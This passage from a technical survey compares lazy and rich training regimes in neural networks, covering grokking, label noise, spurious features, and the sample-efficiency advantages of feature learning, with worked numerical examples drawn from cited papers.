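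Weight decay can even prevent grokking. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, train a classifier with one weak but perfectly reliable feature and many strong features that are pure noise. The reliable feature's coefficient is a product of two weights, so it grows slowly from a small start. The noise features quickly fit most of the training labels, and the reliable feature takes over later, even without weight decay. With 400 examples, 360 noise features and a reliable feature of size 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 pushed the reliable feature's coefficient to zero, and the classifier never generalised. Gning and Dohmatob suggest that the change from lazy to rich may be one case of a more general separation between fast and slow learning.

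#### What is proved about the change of regime

Xu and colleagues consider it an open problem to prove, from start to finish, that a change from lazy to rich training produces grokking. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) shows that with large starting weights and small weight decay, one implicit bias leads a network to an overfitted solution and a second bias later corrects it. Xu and colleagues object that the method only guarantees that the late solution meets the first-order conditions for having the smallest weights, and a solution can meet these without having the smallest weights.

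Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain how weight decay could cause the change. In a homogeneous network of degree D, weight decay stops the outputs from quite reaching the labels. If the kernel is roughly fixed during the early fit, the fraction of the label component left unfitted along a direction with eigenvalue Λ is

Dω/(Λ + Dω)

With D = 2 and ω = 0.001, the relative error is 0.2% for Λ = 1 and 50% for Λ = 0.002, where ω is relative to a loss equal to half the sum of squared errors. The directions that the starting features represent worst therefore keep the largest relative errors, and those errors continue to change the kernel after the network has fitted the training data. In a network trained on modular addition, the kernel did continue to develop the structure the task requires.

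The theory predicts a delay proportional to 1/(ηω), which Pracher and colleagues confirmed on an 84-by-90 grid of learning rates and weight decays. They also point out that linear models have the same scaling, so the timing can't distinguish between the two mechanisms, and the kernel measurements are more relevant evidence. Their equations for the kernel's growth follow a single direction and assume the strength of the feedback between error and kernel stays constant.

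### Features that change all along

If grokking were a sharp switch from lazy to rich training, the internal representations would hardly change until test accuracy began to rise. *Two Speeds of Learning* tests this on modular addition, permutation composition and sparse parity, in which the label depends on the signs of three unknown inputs out of 40. It tracks the representations by their critical dimension, which falls as the classes become easier to separate.

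About 20% to 80% of the total fall on training data, and about 5% to 50% of that on test data, came before test accuracy began to rise. The final layer learned faster than the representation, and before grokking its updates favoured training examples over test examples. This gap almost disappeared in comparison runs that didn't grok.

The result refutes a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which features stay frozen and then suddenly start to change. It is compatible with a weaker version, in which the network fits the training data before its features are good enough to generalise. Even in the weaker version, "lazy" describes the early phase only loosely, since the representations were already changing.

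*Two Speeds of Learning* also discounts the MNIST example, where the researchers enlarged the starting weights more than fourfold and trained on 1,000 of the 60,000 images. The representations got worse during the early phase. The final test accuracy was about 80%, while a support vector machine, a classical method, reaches nearly 98% on MNIST. With ordinary training, the delay disappeared.

The transformer example has a different problem. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, show that dividing the learning rate by α² is correct only for plain gradient descent on the squared loss. AdamW rescales the gradient, so its step size depends mainly on the learning rate. With this correction, going from α = 1 to α = 10 makes the steps about 100 times smaller, so slower grokking is not evidence of laziness. When Singh and colleagues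 kept the learning rate fixed, smaller values of α gave longer delays. The features in their transformers changed continuously throughout training. Kumar and colleagues' polynomial experiments used gradient descent and the squared loss, so they don't have this problem.

### Pushing a run out of the lazy regime

Changing the step size is a more direct way to change the regime. In networks with normalisation layers, multiplying the weights by a constant hardly changes the output, so the effect of a step depends on its size relative to the weights. As the weights grow, the same learning rate changes the features less. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, held the weights at a constant size and raised the learning rate again partway through training. In a transformer learning modular addition, this could trigger grokking at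 any point in the run, and the learning rates that triggered it also changed the features faster.

#### Label noise

Label noise can have a similar effect. In label-noise stochastic gradient descent, each step uses a random example and adds a random error of +σ or −σ to its label. The error is redrawn each time, so the network can't memorise it as it could a fixed wrong label, and the residual never settles at zero.

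*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* proves that this drives a wide two-layer linear network out of the lazy regime. Let neuron i have input weights wᵢ and output weight aᵢ, and let r be the residual on the current example, including the noise. One step of size η gives

aᵢ ← aᵢ − ηr(wᵢ · x) and wᵢ ← wᵢ − ηr aᵢ x

Squaring both and subtracting, the terms of order η cancel, and the imbalance ‖wᵢ‖² − aᵢ² changes by

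η²r² (aᵢ²‖x‖² − (wᵢ · x)²)

Gradient flow keeps this imbalance constant, and a large imbalance makes the network lazy. With finite steps and output weights that start small, the second term, η²r²(wᵢ · x)², dominates and the imbalance shrinks. This term is the square of the change in aᵢ, so the input weights shrink slightly each time the output weights fluctuate. Without label noise, the shrinking stops as the network fits the data, because r goes to zero. Label noise keeps r² around σ², so the shrinking continues. If η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the squared length of wᵢ falls by about 0.01% per step, which adds up over tens of thousands of steps.

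The theorem gives the time to escape as

T = 384 √(ln m) / (σ²η²√m)

where m is the number of neurons. Halving the learning rate makes the escape take four times as many steps, and doubling the noise makes it four times faster.

Escape here means only that each neuron's weights have moved by more than 1/√m, the threshold that proved unreliable earlier. The paper's case for a real change of regime rests on the later stages, in which all the weights become small and the neurons then quickly turn towards the target, as they would from a small initialisation. The proof that the weights become small replaces the output weights with a simple random process that jumps between three values, and the proof that the neurons turn uses gradient descent without noise. Of these three results, only the one about escape is a theorem about label-noise training itself.

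In the experiments, an image classifier trained on 64 CIFAR-10 pictures without label noise closely followed its linearised version. With label noise, its loss curves departed from the linearised ones, and its first-layer weights shrank. Sharpness-aware minimisation also made the loss curves depart, even though it used all 64 pictures at every step and no label noise.

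## Which examples deep networks learn first in each regime

In the solvable models, one can track each direction of the problem separately, but a deep image classifier has far too many directions for that. George and colleagues (2022) therefore tracked groups of training examples to test whether the relative speed of learning easy and hard examples differs between full and linearised training. Difficulty has no agreed definition, so they used several: the position of a point in a simple picture, a published difficulty score, whether the label is wrong, and whether a misleading feature helps.

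### Comparing runs at equal progress

Each comparison trains two copies of a network from the same random weights. One copy trains normally, with output multiplier α = 1. The other trains with α = 100 and a learning rate 10,000 times smaller, which keeps it close to its linearised version.

Full training was faster overall, so George and colleagues compared the two networks when they had the same mean training loss. The comparison is therefore relative, since the network with lower loss on the easy training examples must have higher loss on the hard ones.

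Their first test was a two-dimensional classification task in the shape of a yin-yang symbol, with two large regions and a small disk of the opposite class inside each. They trained a four-layer network in both regimes from 100 random starts, each with 100 random training points. At equal training loss, full training had lower test loss in the large regions, while linearised training did better on the small disks and in the narrow areas next to them.

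### Difficulty scores and wrong labels on CIFAR-10

George and colleagues then trained ResNet18 on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and sorted the images into ten equal groups by C-score. An image's C-score estimates how often networks trained without that image classify it correctly. The normal run lasted 200 epochs (passes through the training set), and the linearised run took 1,000 to converge.

Both networks learned the groups in the same order, from high scores to low. The gaps between the groups were wider under full training, so at equal mean loss the network trained that way was ahead on the easiest images and behind on the hardest. Linearisation narrowed the gaps but kept the order, whereas it reversed the order in the example built for the quadratic model.

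C-scores come from networks trained in the ordinary way, so they may partly measure what is easy for full training in particular. Wrong labels define difficulty without relying on any network. George and colleagues gave 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images a random wrong label and tracked the correctly and wrongly labelled images separately.

At first, both networks learned only the correctly labelled images, and their loss on the wrongly labelled ones rose. An untrained network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3. The normal network began to memorise the wrong labels when its loss on the clean images had fallen to about 1.25, which corresponds to a typical probability of 29% for the correct class. The linearised network began when its loss had fallen to about 1.5, or 22%. The normal network therefore fit the clean images better before it began to memorise, and its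 best test loss was lower.

These two figures come from a single pair of runs, but the same pattern appeared with other random seeds and with a second architecture, VGG11. George and colleagues also checked that the linearised run's small learning rate didn't cause the pattern. With α = 1, accuracy on wrong labels followed nearly the same path relative to progress on the clean images at learning rates from 0.01 down to 0.000001, the rate used in the linearised run.

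Most of the evidence comes from one architecture on small images, with training runs of very different lengths. Comparing networks at the same loss corrects for the difference in training speed, but not for anything else that builds up over 320,000 steps rather than 64,000, such as the effect of random batches. No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison.

### Why full training leaves wrong labels until later

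George and colleagues give a small dataset that reproduces the effect in the quadratic model. Example i has the input

xᵢ = κᵢyᵢ · e₁ + η · eᵢ₊₁

where yᵢ = ±1 is the label it was given, and κᵢ is 1 if that label is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The first coordinate is therefore the true class, which all examples share. Each example also has a coordinate of its own, of size η, which the network can use to memorise it.

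Write ȳ for the list of true classes. The kernel matrix XXᵀ is ȳȳᵀ + η²I, where I is the identity matrix. Its largest eigenvalue is n + η², in the direction of ȳ, and all the others equal η². If q of the n labels are wrong, the given labels split into

y = (1 − 2q/n) · ȳ + the rest

With 15% wrong labels, the first part is 0.7 · ȳ. Fitting it moves the outputs on correctly labelled examples 70% of the way to their labels. It also moves the outputs on wrongly labelled examples towards their true classes and away from their given labels, so the loss on wrong labels rises at first. To memorise the wrong labels, the network has to fit the remaining part.

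With n = 100, q = 15 and η = 10, the kernel eigenvalues are 200 for the true classes and 100 for the rest. We can treat the rest as one direction because its eigenvalues are all equal. The linearised model therefore learns the true-class part only twice as fast as the rest. The input–label correlations are 99 and 71, an even smaller ratio, but under full training the coefficients grow exponentially at first, so from θ₀ = 0.001 the lead of the true-class direction compounds. When each model has learned half of the true-class part, the linearised one has fitted 29% of the rest and the fully trained one 11%.

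The table compares the two at equal progress on the correctly labelled examples. Outputs are multiplied by the given label, so 1 means a perfect fit. For a wrongly labelled example, a negative value means the model predicts the true class.

| Output on correctly labelled examples | Output on wrongly labelled examples, linearised | Output on wrongly labelled examples, full training |
|---|---|---|
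| 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | −0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.15 |

The linearised model memorises the wrong labels from the start, while the fully trained model first predicts the true classes of the mislabelled examples. Smaller initial weights θ₀ would delay memorisation further under full training but would not change the linearised model's results.

The difference between the regimes depends on η. With η = 1, the eigenvalues are 101 and 1, and even the linearised model learns the true classes long before the rest. When the output on correctly labelled examples reaches 0.6, the output on mislabelled ones is −0.56 in the linearised model and −0.60 under full training. The regimes differ noticeably only if the starting kernel doesn't already separate the shared pattern from the details of individual examples.

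### What later work found about label noise

The 2022 result is that networks learn clean examples first, and that this tendency is stronger in full training than in linearised training. Later work has mostly tested whether networks learn clean examples first.

*On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* (2023) explains the early phase through gradients. In this account, the correctly labelled examples dominate the first updates, which raises the error on the wrongly labelled ones, and this dominance fades later in training. The same cancellation occurs in the toy data, where 15 wrong labels offset 15 of the 85 correct ones, leaving the net effect of 70 correct labels. Because the cancellation operates from the first step, when the two regimes still coincide, it is also consistent with both of George and colleagues' networks having such a phase.

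*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves the order in which a two-layer convolutional network learns outside the lazy regime. Each input has two patches, one containing a signal that depends on the class and the other containing random noise. By the end of the first stage, the network predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabelled ones. In the second stage, it memorises a constant fraction of the wrong labels. The proof assumes a particular balance between signal and noise. It has no counterpart for the lazy regime, so it doesn't show that rich training separates the stages more cleanly than lazy training does.

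In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), fully connected networks learned the true classes before they memorised the wrong labels. After five epochs, networks trained on data with 20% wrong labels predicted the true class for 96% of the mislabelled examples, and those trained with 80% wrong labels did so for 83%. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12, after test accuracy had peaked between epochs 3 and 6.

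Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order in two-layer networks trained on modular arithmetic with full batches, where every step uses all the examples. In the first epochs, the networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones. This happened with several optimisers, and the gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong. They attribute the faster fitting to full batches, which can give a wrongly labelled example a larger push than a correctly labelled one.

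Liu and Lu saw the same order in a three-layer network on MNIST, where the patterns that correct examples share are easy to find. The order may therefore not be specific to modular arithmetic, which networks usually memorise before they find any such pattern. Full batches can't be the whole reason either, because the usual order follows from the 2025 theorem, which assumes them. It is therefore less clear when networks learn clean examples first than the 2022 experiments suggested.

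#### Memorisation from lazy and rich starts

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, compare the two kinds of initialisation. They analyse gradient flow on data whose labels depend on a single direction of the input, plus noise. Their calculation replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions, and its results matched simulations of real two-layer networks.

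From a rich (mean-field) initialisation, the network learns the relevant feature in a time that doesn't depend on the number of neurons, m. It begins to overfit only at a time proportional to m, and it gradually unlearns the feature as it fits the noise.

From a lazy start with large enough output weights, the network learns in a time of order 1/m and fits the noise in a time of order 1. Both times are about m times shorter than from a rich start, so their ratio is about the same. However, the lazy network learns only the best linear approximation to the target before it begins to memorise.

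### Misleading features

A wrong label is hard to learn because it conflicts with what the other examples have in common. A correct label can also conflict with the other examples if most of them contain a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it.

George and colleagues used two standard datasets of this kind. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair. 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. In Waterbirds, the task was to tell water birds from land birds, and most of the water birds appear in front of water. They trained networks with α = 0.5, 1 and 100 and measured accuracy on balanced sets with 180 images for each combination of label and spurious feature.

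Early in training, the near-linear network had the highest accuracy on the balanced test sets. When the networks were equally accurate on images that fit the misleading correlation, the near-linear one was more accurate on images that conflicted with it. Under full non-linear training, networks learned the majority examples faster and relied more on the misleading feature.

The advantage disappeared later in training, when all three networks reached similar accuracy and the two non-linear ones were slightly ahead on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so "lazy" there means keeping features that were already good at recognising objects. The Waterbirds result is therefore weak evidence about lazy training from random weights.

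#### A spurious feature in the quadratic model

For the matching toy data, George and colleagues add a coordinate that always agrees with the label:

xᵢ = κᵢyᵢ · e₁ + λyᵢ · e₂ + η · eᵢ₊₂

Now every label is correct. The first coordinate is the spurious feature, which agrees with the label for the majority (κᵢ = 1) and disagrees for q minority examples. The second is the core feature, which always agrees with the label but is smaller, since λ < 1.

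With n = 100, q = 10, λ = 0.3 and η = 10, the direction with the largest kernel eigenvalue has a weight of 0.97 on the spurious feature and 0.24 on the core one. Fitting this direction moves the network's outputs 84% of the way to the correct labels on majority examples, but 72% of the way to the wrong labels on minority examples. Fitting a second direction, which mostly contrasts the core feature with the spurious one, corrects this. The first direction has a larger kernel eigenvalue than the second (206 against 103) and a larger input–label correlation (118 against 57), so the network learns it first in both the lazy and rich regimes.

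As with label noise, full training separates the two directions more than linearised training does, because its early growth is exponential. When the average output on the majority reaches 0.5, the average on the minority is 0.16 in the linearised model and −0.35 under full training from θ₀ = 0.001, so only the linearised model is getting the minority right on average at that point. Both models eventually fit all the examples perfectly.

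### Shortcuts in both regimes

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) show in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that the frozen kernel of a lazy network also favours shortcuts, which are spurious features that are easy to learn. In their linear model, the inputs form clusters, and the kernel eigenvalue of a cluster's direction grows with the share of the data in that cluster. For example, if two clusters have centres of length 1 at right angles, contain 95% and 5% of the data, and have a variance of 0.1 in every direction, the eigenvalues are 1.05 and 0.15. The linearised model therefore learns the large cluster's direction seven times faster.

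The imbalance remains after any training, lazy or rich, that reaches the best linear fit. That fit has a weight of 0.95/1.05 ≈ 0.90 on the large cluster's direction and 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.33 on the small cluster's. Both weights would be 1 if the clusters had no spread.

Lim and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA and measured how well different labellings of the images aligned with its tangent kernel. Shortcut labels aligned better than the true ones. But they had identified the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so some alignment was likely from the outset. They also didn't train with the kernel frozen, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the bias comes from the starting kernel.

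Two earlier papers also found such a bias in the lazy regime. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) found that networks rely on a few directions of the input in both the lazy and rich regimes. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that shortcut bias was stronger in non-linear models than in linear ones and increased with depth, and used tangent kernels to trace the bias to the architecture's non-linearity. The linear models in that comparison are linear in their inputs, so it does not compare linearised training with full training.

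Even without labels, a network can learn faster on images that fit a spurious correlation than on images that conflict with it. *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling* (2023) reports this for SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same image. Part of the head start must therefore come from the images themselves, as it does with a fixed kernel.

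#### When the spurious feature blocks the real one

For rich training, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a stronger result than a delay in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is −x₁x₂, so neither x₁ nor x₂ alone predicts the label. The spurious feature x₃ equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples.

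The weights on x₃ grow exponentially from the start. The weights on the useful combination of x₁ and x₂ also grow, but their head start is smaller by a factor of about √d, which is 10 for 100-dimensional inputs. Once the network fits the majority through x₃, the loss on those examples is small, and so is the gradient that would move the weights toward the real rule. If λ shrinks fast enough as d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even when the data would be enough to learn the rule without x₃ present.

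With a weaker correlation, some neurons in their simulations picked up the real rule at around step 500, while others kept the spurious feature. An idealised equation for one neuron gives the growth rate of the useful weights in this later phase as

2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ)

The rate is 0.40 if 10% of the examples contradict the spurious feature and 0.09 if 1% do, so the wait is several times longer when counterexamples are rarer. A lazy network would also learn x₃ first, because a frozen tangent kernel fits linear functions before quadratic ones, though LaBonte and Muthukumar don't analyse this case.

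#### Optimiser and amount of data

George and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum for all their runs on CelebA and Waterbirds. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that on these two datasets and two text benchmarks, networks trained with Adam had significantly higher accuracy on their worst group than those trained with stochastic gradient descent. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between α = 1 and α = 100 with Adam, for which dividing the learning rate by α² would no longer be the right correction.

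The amount of training data also affects which feature a network uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, which means minimising the combined length of a rule and the information needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while the true rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut's mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the true rule gives a shorter total after about 1,900 examples. In the paper's experiments, networks moved from simple to complex features in the order this theory predicts as the training set grew.

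*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) discusses using the lazy regime or early stopping to limit reliance on simple features. It warns that either could lower accuracy on data similar to the training set, so a practical method would have to weigh that loss against better accuracy on data that differ from it.

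## What feature learning does for generalisation

Rich and lazy training can reach different solutions, so their errors on new examples can also differ. The strongest proofs in favour of rich training concern targets that depend on only a few features of a high-dimensional input. For such targets, a network that learns features can need far fewer examples than its linearised version.

### Sparse targets

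Woodworth and colleagues analyse linear regression with d independent Gaussian inputs, of which only r affect the label. The ℓ1 solution, which their diagonal network reaches from vanishingly small weights, predicts well with on the order of r·log d examples, while the ℓ2 solution, which lazy training reaches, needs on the order of d. If 10 of 10,000 inputs matter, r·log d is about 92, compared with 10,000 for d.

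The ℓ2 solution does badly because it contains only the part of the true coefficient vector that lies in the span of the training inputs. With n random inputs in d dimensions, that part has on average a fraction n/d of the vector's squared length. With 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, the lazy model fits the training labels perfectly, but even without label noise, its test error is 99% of the error from always predicting zero.

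This gain requires longer training, and the training time grows as the starting weights shrink. Close to the minimum number of examples, the network generalises only if σ₀ is extremely small, but with slightly more examples a much larger σ₀ is enough. Woodworth and colleagues therefore suggest using the largest σ₀ at which the network still generalises. In their experiments with deep non-linear networks, standard initialisations were at the edge of the kernel regime.

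The gap is similar for filling in the missing entries of a d × d matrix of low rank r. The solution with the smallest nuclear norm recovers the matrix from about d^1.2 · r known entries, up to logarithmic factors, while the lazy solution needs on the order of d². For a rank-one matrix with 1,000 rows and columns, that is about 4,000 entries compared with all one million.

### The cost of a fixed kernel

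With a fixed kernel, the number of examples needed to learn a non-linear target depends on the target's polynomial degree. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) analyses a two-layer network with fixed random hidden weights, where training adjusts only the output weights. The inputs are distributed uniformly on a sphere in d dimensions. If the number of examples is well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and the network has many more neurons than examples, the trained model learns the part of the target up to degree ℓ and none of the higher-degree part.

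With d = 100, a model trained on 5,000 examples learns only the linear part of the target. With 100,000 examples it also learns the quadratic part, but it needs well over a million to learn the cubic part. Adding neurons doesn't help once they far outnumber the examples.

The space of degree-ℓ polynomials in d inputs has on the order of d^ℓ dimensions, and n examples can determine at most n coefficients. A rotation-invariant kernel treats all polynomials of the same degree alike, so it needs on the order of d^ℓ examples even if the target uses just one of them.

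The disadvantage of lazy training is greatest for multi-index targets, which depend on the input only through a few projections. The simplest case is a single neuron, σ(w* · x). *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network with one hidden neuron learns such a target from about d·log d examples. The corresponding kernel method's error stays above a fixed level for any sample size polynomial in d.

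### How a network finds the relevant directions

Early in training, the gradient moves each neuron's input weights along a weighted average of the training inputs, in which inputs with larger labels count for more. With Gaussian inputs, the parts of each input perpendicular to the relevant directions are independent of the label, so their contributions cancel on average, apart from a term along the neuron's current weights. The remaining noise has length about √(d/n), so once n is several times d, the average points mostly into the relevant directions.

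Once the network has found the relevant directions, it only has to fit a function of those directions. If a cubic target depends on 3 of 1,000 directions, a fixed kernel needs on the order of a billion examples to learn it. A network that learns features needs thousands of examples to find the three directions and few more to fit the cubic function.

This argument is simplest when the target has a linear part. For a purely quadratic target, the initial pull is weaker by a factor of about √d, because it is proportional to the neuron's small random overlap with the relevant direction. The pull strengthens as the overlap grows.

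Chizat and colleagues tested a case of this kind by training 50-neuron networks on 1,000 examples, with 100-dimensional inputs and a three-neuron teacher. The test loss rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the linearised model's loss. Stopping each run at its best test loss did not remove the difference between small and large starting weights.

Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, show the same effect on unseen regions of the input. Their inputs are the cosines and sines of two angles, and the label indicates whether exactly one of the sines is positive. The researchers left a patch of angle pairs out of training. Networks that started from small weights learned to ignore the cosines and predicted the labels in the patch correctly, while those that started from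 large weights did not. Angles such as 60° and 120° have the same sine, so for a network that uses only the sines, a pair left out of training can be equivalent to one in the training set.

#### An estimate from probability

*Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) estimates how many examples a network needs to learn a target. It treats a trained network as a random draw from all networks with weights of typical size, giving more probability to those that fit the data. Under this treatment, the number of examples must be at least proportional to −ln p, where p is the probability that a random network resembles the target before any data is taken into account.

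Take a network with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, and a cubic target that depends on one direction. There are two ways for a random network to resemble it:

- One neuron happens to have large weights in the right places. Its input weights must line up with the relevant direction, which has a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰, and its output weight must be unusually large, which also has a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰. So −ln p is about 100.
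- All neurons stay ordinary, and their sum happens to match the target. The output along the target then has a variance equal to the kernel eigenvalue, which is at most 1 in 171,600 if K(x, x) = 1. So −ln p is at least 85,800.

The first case corresponds to feature learning and the second to lazy training. The estimate applies to networks trained for a long time with noise and weight decay, and several of its steps are heuristic. It doesn't show that ordinary gradient descent finds the useful neuron in a reasonable time.

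#### Complexity after training

Feature learning can also make a network simpler in a measurable sense. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, bound the gap between training and test error by an effective dimension computed from the parameter gradients at the end of training. For a model that is linear in its parameters, it equals

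Σ_k (μ_k/(μ_k + λ))²

where the μ_k are the kernel eigenvalues and λ is the strength of the weight penalty. With 1,000 eigenvalues of 1 and λ = 0.1, the effective dimension is 826. If training raises ten eigenvalues to 100 and shrinks the rest to 0.001, it falls to about 10. A non-linear network also needs a correction for the curvature of the loss. The bound covers new labels at the training inputs, so it says little about unseen inputs, and a low effective dimension is no use if the model fits the wrong function.

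### Lazy networks with too few neurons

The proofs so far concern the number of examples. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, instead assume unlimited data and ask what a network of limited width can represent. The target is a quadratic function xᵀBx of d Gaussian inputs, up to a constant, and the neurons square their inputs. If the network has N < d neurons, the linearised network leaves a share of the target's variance unexplained that is on average

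(1 − N/d)²(1 − T) + (1 − N/d)T, where T = Tr(B)²/(d‖B‖²)

and ‖B‖² is the sum of squared entries of B. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and the target depends equally on 100 directions, so that T = 0.1. The paper's formulas then give these unexplained shares:

| Neurons | Training only the output weights | Linearised network | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% | 91% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 82% | 0% |
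| 500 | 97% | 28% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0% | 0% |

The linearised network fits the target along its random starting directions, most of which miss the important directions, those with the largest eigenvalues of B. Full training moves the neurons to these important directions. With at least as many neurons as inputs, the random directions span the whole space and the gap between the linearised and fully trained networks disappears. Ghorbani and colleagues expect the gap to persist at larger widths for higher-degree targets, which the linearised network can't fit with a number of neurons proportional to d.

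### Same-different reasoning

A task can also have a simple rule that doesn't depend on a few fixed directions. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) train two-layer ReLU networks to decide whether two vectors are identical. The training pairs are built from L vectors, called symbols, and the test pairs use new symbols.

A small set of neurons can solve this task. A neuron with weights (v, −v) computes v · z₁ − v · z₂, which is zero if the two vectors are the same. A neuron with weights (v, v) responds to both identical and different pairs. If the first type has a large output weight towards "different" and the second has a small one towards "same", the network classifies every identical pair correctly. If the large weight is 10 times the small one, the network also classifies about 94% of different pairs correctly, whatever the dimension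 of the vectors.

Networks trained in the rich regime developed neurons of these two types. Tong and Pehlevan approximate their accuracy on new symbols as

½ + ½Φ(√(2(L² − L)/(13(π − 2))))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This gives 91% for three training symbols and 97.5% for five. The dimension d doesn't appear, and simulations matched the formula. For lazy networks, Tong and Pehlevan prove that the test error falls at least as fast as exp(−L/d²), up to a constant. The number of symbols needed therefore grows no faster than d², and in simulations the growth was consistent with this. At d = 100, that is thousands of symbols instead of five.

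Richer networks also needed fewer examples on two image versions of the task, one with random bit patterns and one with shapes made of five squares. In the third version, networks had to judge whether two CIFAR-100 photographs, drawn from classes absent from training, belonged to the same class. Moderately rich networks did well with few training classes, but the richest one did worst. Tong and Pehlevan suspect overfitting.

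### Image classifiers

The first direct comparison on deep networks came from Chizat and colleagues, who raised the output multiplier α of a convolutional network from 1 to 10⁷ on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy fell sharply and then levelled off. They also trained widened versions of two standard architectures at α = 1 and α = 10⁷, with these results:

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
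| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |

Two methods with features fixed in advance had reached 82.3% and 84.2%, so the linearised networks did worse than other linear methods too.

The low training accuracy shows that poor optimisation explains part of the gap. The linearised networks had enough parameters to fit all the images, but their kernels were so poorly conditioned that training never fitted the slowest directions. Chizat and colleagues cite a linearised network designed to avoid this problem, which reached 77.4% accuracy without data augmentation. Compared with that network, the standard networks' advantage is about 13 points instead of about 30.

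By 2020, the evidence from other datasets was mixed. According to Ghorbani and colleagues, several studies had found that suitable kernels could replace networks with little loss of accuracy, while at least two found a larger gap for convolutional networks. In *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), a study of forgetting, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues varied the richness γ directly. When they trained ResNets on all of CIFAR-10 at once, the test error fell at every width as γ rose from near zero to 1, and wider networks did better.

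### Tasks on which fixed features are good enough

Ghorbani and colleagues' 2020 paper offers an explanation for the mixed results. The theorems that favour networks assume that the inputs vary equally in all directions, whereas images vary most in their coarse patterns, which also carry most of the information about the label. In their model, the target depends on d₀ of the d input directions, and the inputs have variance r² along those directions and 1 along the others. A kernel method then behaves as if the input had

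d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

dimensions. With d = 1,000 and d₀ = 10, a quadratic target takes on the order of a million examples if r² = 1, about 1,600 if r² = 25, and about 100 if r² = 100.

They tested this idea on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, using fully connected networks, their linearised versions and the corresponding kernels. All of these had similar accuracy on the original pictures. They then added noise to the fine detail of the training and test pictures, which made the inputs vary more equally in all directions. As the noise increased, the accuracy of the kernels and linearised networks fell quickly, while that of the fully trained networks fell much less. This supports the explanation, though real images, unlike the data in the model, don't have a single set of important directions.

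#### In-context learning

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to infer a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Researchers often attribute it to specialised circuits that form inside transformers. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) shows that a fixed kernel can do a simple version of it.

Each input contains several pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow a hidden linear rule, plus a new x whose y the model must predict. The training data use only a limited number of rules, 16 in one experiment. A model has to find which of the 16 rules fits the pairs best and apply it to minimise the training error, but it has to do ridge regression on the pairs to handle new rules.

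Kernel regression learned these solutions in turn as the number of examples grew. It first predicted with the average training rule. It then learned terms of degree three, such as yᵢ(xᵢ · x), which multiply a label, its input and the new input. The sum of these terms approximates ridge regression, so the error on new rules fell. With more data, the kernel learned higher-degree terms that depend on the 16 training rules, and the error on new rules rose again.

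Turnbull and Simon interpret generalisation here as underfitting of the memorising solution. Their theory also correctly predicted that removing the higher-order statistics of the training rules, while keeping the number of rules the same, would substantially delay memorisation in transformers, which do learn features.

The result shows that in-context learning doesn't require feature learning in principle, but not that large language models do without it. Turnbull and Simon accept that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient. This is because the number of cubic products of the inputs grows quickly with the size of the problem. By a rough count, each input has 47 numbers and about 18,000 cubic products with 7 pairs and 5-dimensional x, and 860 numbers and more than 100 million products with 40 pairs and 20 dimensions.

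### Where learned features hurt

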